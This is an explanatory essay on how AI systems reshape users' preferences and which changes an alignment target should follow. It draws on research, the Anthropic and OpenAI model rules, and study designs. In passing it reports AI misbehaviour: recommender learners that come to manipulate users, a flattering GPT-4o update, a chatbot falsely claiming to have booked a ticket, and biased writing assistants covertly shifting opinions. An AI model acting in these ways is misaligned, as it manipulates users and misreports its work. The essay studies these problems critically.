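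Planning ahead matters for users as well. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models people who decide deliberately whether to engage with a post but then let impulse determine how long they stay. It examines how much foresight they need to steer the algorithm toward what they want. For example, someone might skip an enjoyable cat video to avoid being shown ten more. People who care mostly about the next few minutes will find this harder, so a developer who relies on users to correct the algorithm may get the least correction from the people it influences most.

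## Deciding whether an alignment target should follow adapted behavior

None of the eight formal targets gives acceptable results in every case, so a developer must also decide which changes in people the target should follow. The four main positions are to follow what people want now, to keep to preferences the system did not form, to follow only changes that came about legitimately, and to stop the system from making people too alike.

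Whether an alignment target should follow adapted behavior matters more for some changes than others. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or achievement. Learning to write shorter prompts usually changes only the means to a goal, but someone who comes to enjoy insulting opponents has a new want, which may conflict with values they still hold.

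### Following what people want now

People have always learned what to want partly from their tools. A photographer who buys a long lens may become interested in birds, and a camera shop that offered her only what she liked before would serve her badly. Kanwal and Tran don't hold this position, but the research they review supports its premise that people work out many of their preferences while acting, choosing and answering questions. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favored a medical treatment when they read its survival rate but not when they read the equivalent death rate. If preferences depend this much on wording, people may have no stable earlier preferences for a developer to return to.

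This position also limits the developer's power, because a company that overrides what its users want today needs its own view of what is good for them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) raises this worry about a related idea, that models should decide which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society. It says OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* likewise commits the company to intellectual freedom, meaning that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

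If an alignment target follows adapted behavior, a developer can meet it by changing the users. For example, if a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he will enjoy seeing conspiracy theories, and his high ratings will count in the system's favor. A defender of such a target can reply that following a new preference is different from rewarding a system for creating it. The developer could show Bob what he now asks for without ever training the system on how much his ratings rose.

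That rule is sensible but hard to follow. In Krueger and colleagues' simulations, selecting the best of many learners favored those that changed users, even though no learner was trying to do so. The rule also gives the developer no reason to help Bob after he has been harmed.

### Holding to preferences the system did not form

To judge whether a system is good for people, a developer needs a standard that the system cannot change. Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls preferences like the fox's adaptive, because they shift to fit the available options without the person noticing. If people rate a chatbot highly because they have stopped expecting anything better, their ratings are a poor measure of how good its answers are. Not every adaptation to an AI system is adaptive in Elster's sense.

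People's preferences from before they used the system may also be adaptive, so targeting those instead may not solve the problem. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and seemed to feel no anger about it until a government program changed how they saw their situation. Their earlier contentment was the adaptive preference, and the program improved their judgment. Nussbaum therefore judges people's situations by whether they have certain basic capabilities, such as bodily health. This avoids relying on adapted preferences, but someone has to decide which capabilities count.

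Another version is based on what people would endorse on reflection. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) apply this test to reliance in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from its chatbot Claude. They accept the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. But if they have said they want to improve their own skills, writing it for them may not be in their interest.

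Reflection is a weaker safeguard if the system has changed how the person reflects. Bob might endorse his new views after long thought, but base that thought on sources the system led him to trust. One reply is to consider what the person valued before the change as well as after it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that people who expect to change should give weight to the values of their past, present and future selves.

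In the earlier example of the feed, the usual posts score 60 by the user's old and new tastes alike, while the new posts score 10 by the old tastes and 100 by the new ones. If the new tastes have weight w, the new posts score

(1 − w) × 10 + w × 100 = 10 + 90w

This exceeds 60 only if w is above 5/9, or about 56%. With equal weights, the feed would keep showing the usual posts.

But suppose the feed could make her so enthusiastic that she would give the new posts 20 points a day instead of 10. They would score 200 by her new tastes, and 105 with equal weights. A system can therefore override a person's present preferences by making their future self more enthusiastic. Pettigrew is concerned with people who choose for themselves, whereas a company that picks the weights for its users may profit from the change in their tastes. So it also matters how the later self came about.

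### Judging how the change came about

Nora Ammann's essays on the value change problem (2023) distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes in values, based more on the process than on the values someone ends up with. In her account, a process is illegitimate roughly to the extent that it weakens a person's ability to notice where it is leading and change course. If a friend takes you to concerts until you love jazz, you remain free to stop going, whereas a feed that gradually removes everything but jazz gives you less chance to notice what you are missing.

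Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints with a similar purpose. The last two columns of the table show how they apply to Bob and to Diana, the tired woman whom a system nudged to exercise.

| Constraint | What it requires | Bob | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system doesn't cause too much conflict between a person's wants, goals and values | Unclear | Probably passes |
| Reflective endorsement | The person, at the end, doesn't regret the course taken | Passes | Passes |
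| Bounded influence | Preferences stay within set limits of a baseline | Probably fails | Depends on the limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind the preferences don't grow | Fails | Passes |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The system keeps options open when unsure what the person wants | Probably fails | Probably passes |

The constraint on factual error separates the two cases. Endorsement alone cannot, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the person's final preferences. If the system had instead led Bob to watch true-crime videos for six hours a day and be glad of it, the constraint would not help, because he could do so without believing anything false. The verdict would then depend mostly on the limits on influence and on whether the habit conflicted with his other goals.

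Those limits have an odd feature. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences with the ones they would have under a baseline policy, and add up the gap over time:

gap on day 1 + gap on day 2 + … + gap on day T ≤ B

Suppose the budget, B, is 3. A nudge that permanently shifts Diana's preferences by 0.1 uses up the budget in 30 days, even if the system never influences her again. A shift of 0.5 that disappears after five days uses only 2.5. A lasting benefit can therefore use more of the budget than a brief but intense manipulation. A developer could avoid this by choosing a baseline that also improves. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education, the right comparison may be a human tutor.

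Critics can object that choosing the baseline and the limits brings back the value judgments that the developer hoped to avoid. Kanwal and Tran largely agree, and acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is not enough where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. They answer that every approach needs such judgments, and that writing them down lets other people dispute them. This is a good reply if outsiders can see and challenge the limits, but a company that sets them privately is judging its own influence.

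### Keeping people varied

Even if every individual change passes these tests, the combined result could be bad. For example, each writer may be glad of an assistant's help, while millions of essays come to make the same argument. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less diverse. Asking each person whether they endorsed the change would not reveal this loss, because it appears only across the group.

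A loss of variety can also make a system look better aligned than it is, because less varied behavior is easier to predict. In the email example from Castro and colleagues, the variance in formality falls from 1 to 0.72. A model that always predicts average formality has an average squared error equal to the variance, so its error would fall by 28% even though it had learned nothing and nobody's tastes had changed.

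The same problem can arise when people would lose money, time or reputation by making an unusual choice. They may conform only to avoid that loss, and a model trained on their behavior will treat this as agreement. Unusual requests also show developers what a model fails to understand, so a system that discourages them makes its mistakes harder for developers to find.

Askell and colleagues share part of this concern. They warn against "a homogenization of views" because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

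However, people sometimes become more alike because they have learned something, such as that smoking is dangerous, and that is no loss. Someone who wants an ordinary formal email also should not get an eccentric one for the sake of variety. These are stronger objections to making variety a goal than to limiting what the system does. A developer can check whether its product makes unusual choices harder, and exclude questions that have a factual answer. It would still have to decide how much variety is enough and find a good way to measure it, because randomizing the defaults would increase variety but produce emails that suit nobody in particular.

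### The positions applied to four cases

The table shows whether a developer who held each position would let its system follow the change.

| Change | Current preferences | Preferences the system did not form | Legitimate process | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terser prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with care over defaults |
| A borrowed word | Yes | No clear objection | Yes, unless the person minds once told | Only within limits |
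| A more hostile post | Depends on whether posts or stated wishes count | No, if the hostility is new | Depends on what the person believed | No clear answer |
| An opinion shifted by a biased writing assistant | Yes | No | No | No, if it pushes many people the same way |

The positions lead to the same conclusion about **terser prompts** because the user still wants the same thing, such as a translation, even when the request is only two words long. But short prompts leave more for the model to fill in, and if it fills the gaps in the same way for everyone, the answers will become more alike. Asking a clarifying question would help, but it would take up some of the time the user had saved.

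**Borrowed words** are harder to judge by how people acquired them. Almost nobody in Yakura and colleagues' image game noticed the chatbot's choice of words. Unnoticed influence is normally a bad sign, but people also pick up words from friends without noticing, and saying "mug" instead of "cup" is harmless. Some speakers may have dropped "delve" once they associated it with ChatGPT, which would suggest that they did not endorse the habit. The developer's clearest reason to act is concern for variety in language. It can stop its model from overusing "delve" without trying to change how anyone speaks.

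People who think an alignment target should follow current preferences disagree about hostile posts, because what someone posts can conflict with what they say they want. The two conflicted for the political parties that complained to Facebook.

Judging adapted behavior by the process that produced it depends on what the poster believed. A politician who mistakes a large audience for approval is acting on a factual error that the platform's like count encourages. Another politician may understand the difference and still enjoy insulting people, both before and after joining the platform. This second politician passes every test based only on the poster's preferences. Whether to promote hostile posts also depends partly on the harm to others, including the people insulted, which a developer who considers only the poster will miss.

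Developers would disagree most about the **shifted opinion**. After writing with a biased assistant, a person may sincerely hold the new view, so a developer who follows current preferences would help them argue for it. A developer who follows earlier preferences would need a record of the earlier opinion. A developer who judges how the opinion changed would object to the hidden bias, especially since warnings did not prevent the shift in the follow-up experiments. That developer could accept an equally large shift that came from balanced arguments.

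If an assistant's bias has changed people's opinions, the developer can remove the bias, tell users about it, and let them reconsider. The change doesn't by itself justify having the assistant argue people back to their old opinion. That would be a second attempt to influence them, and some would have changed their minds without the bias.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about influence

Anthropic's published rules draw on several of these positions. Askell and colleagues want Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Claude may try to change someone's mind with evidence and sound arguments, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. They consider it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out.

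Under the rules, some dependence is acceptable. Askell and colleagues compare justified trust in an AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is healthy as long as it depends on the source's reliability. They want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it helps them and not out of compulsion. In an example close to the writing cases, they say that a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want major changes to its content.

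The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, puts more weight on what users ask for (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI aims to maximize users' autonomy as far as is safe, and rules out using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, this version also added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages behavior that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Users and developers cannot override this section. The latest update, on August 18, 2026, clarified the principles on relationships with teenagers and on how to handle false premises.

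OpenAI also says it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This requires someone to judge which time is beneficial instead of simply following users' behavior. Under another rule, which deals with gradual drift, a model can adjust its tone to context but should give up its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity only on explicit instruction, so that the user can see the change.

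Some products put other goals ahead of what the user currently wants. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of a math tutor whose developer has told it to give a ninth-grade student hints instead of the full solution. A student who asks for the answer may rate the hints badly but still learn more from them than from the full solution.

These rules mostly concern what a model does in a conversation, so they address persuasion better than side effects. The word "delve" spread without ChatGPT having to persuade anyone to say it. A model can also follow the rules in each conversation while its developer trains the next version on ratings from people whom the current one has changed. OpenAI says the Model Spec describes the behavior it wants, not every detail of how it produces that behavior. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany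 criticizes Anthropic for giving little context on how the constitution enters Claude's training. He adds that Anthropic avoids discussing possible conflicts between Claude's loyalty to the company and its commitment to an environment in which people can trust what AI tells them.

Publishing rules for a model also doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the flattering GPT-4o update violated OpenAI's own Model Spec. Both companies acknowledge that their models can fall short of these rules, and OpenAI now publishes tests of whether its models comply with the Model Spec. But to find out whether people have changed, a developer has to study the people as well as the model.

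### What a developer can do, and what it costs

A developer can **record a baseline** by asking new users about their opinions, goals and standards before they try a feature, or by having them do a short task without it. The developer can then see which individuals changed. Recording a baseline takes users' time and requires the developer to store sensitive answers. It also comes too late for people who have already used a similar product elsewhere, as some of the new Copilot users probably had.

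Asking people for their opinions beforehand can affect the result, which is why Jakesch and colleagues did not do it. The developer could check for this effect by surveying only a random half of the new users at the start and comparing the two halves later.

**A developer needs a comparison group that does not use the system.** Without one, it cannot tell its own influence from a change that was happening anyway. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study from before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook became less polarized and reported greater well-being. They also followed the news less, which shows that people kept off a system lose its benefits too. To limit that loss, a writing assistant's developer could withhold only the suggestions and leave the spelling checker on. Some people in the comparison group will still use a competitor's product, which makes the measured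 effect smaller.

The group may also have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a simple experiment needs about

people per group = 15.7 / d²

Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations after people wrote with a biased assistant, and detecting an effect of that size would take roughly 390 people per group. The alternative rankers changed polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which would take about 21,500 per group to detect. Adding a baseline measurement to the comparison between groups reduces these numbers. If people's earlier answers correlate at 0.8 with their later ones, and the analysis adjusts for them, the experiment needs only 36% as many people (1 − 0.8²), or about 140 and 7,800 per group.

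**Delayed ratings.** Someone who receives flattering advice about a quarrel may rate it highly at first, but lower after talking to the other person. A rating collected a week later can reflect such consequences. It would also expose the chatbot that falsely claimed to have booked a ticket. But fewer people will answer, so the developer must send more requests for each rating, and those who do answer may not be typical. The developer must also keep a record of the conversation until the answer arrives.

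Waiting also slows down training, and a later rating isn't always better. If the system has changed the person in the meantime, the delayed rating reflects their new preferences. Bob would rate his first conspiracy video more highly a year later than on the day he saw it. Delayed ratings therefore work best for advice and tasks whose results people can check, and less well for judging changes in taste or belief.

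The developer could show people how their feed, prompts or opinions have changed and **ask whether they endorse the change**. This respects their judgment and can reveal a conflict between what they do and what they want. But people tend to value an option more after they have chosen it, according to research that Kanwal and Tran review. Answers also depend on how the question is worded, and some users will dislike learning how much the company has recorded about them.

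The developer can also ask members of the comparison group, who will have changed over the same months, whether they endorse their changes. If 80% of both groups do, their endorsement may mostly reflect that people like who they have become. The developer could also ask people beforehand which changes they would welcome, since Diana might have asked for hers and Bob probably would not.

A real choice is better evidence than an answer to a survey. A platform could offer to restore someone's old feed, including the accounts they followed then, and see whether they keep it after a few weeks. Elster suggests that preferences that have adjusted to a lack of options should change back when the options return, while preferences that come from learning should last. The test is imperfect, because habit can also make a preference last. It would also require the platform to keep old versions of people's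 feeds, and some users would spend weeks with a feed they like less.

Few products need to meet all of these requirements. Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool that people use briefly needs less scrutiny than one that remembers and advises them for years. If people write terser prompts, a developer can just check that the model still understands what they want. When the concern is that people borrow the model's words, the developer can compare its vocabulary with that of human writers before release. Feeds and writing assistants that may change opinions justify a study with a baseline, a comparison group and a follow-up some months later.

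If such a test finds a change that people did not want, the developer should stop treating the affected users' new ratings as independent evidence that the system is good. It could give more weight to ratings from the comparison group, or from before the change. However, it would then learn less from its most active users, who know the product best but have also had the most exposure to its influence.
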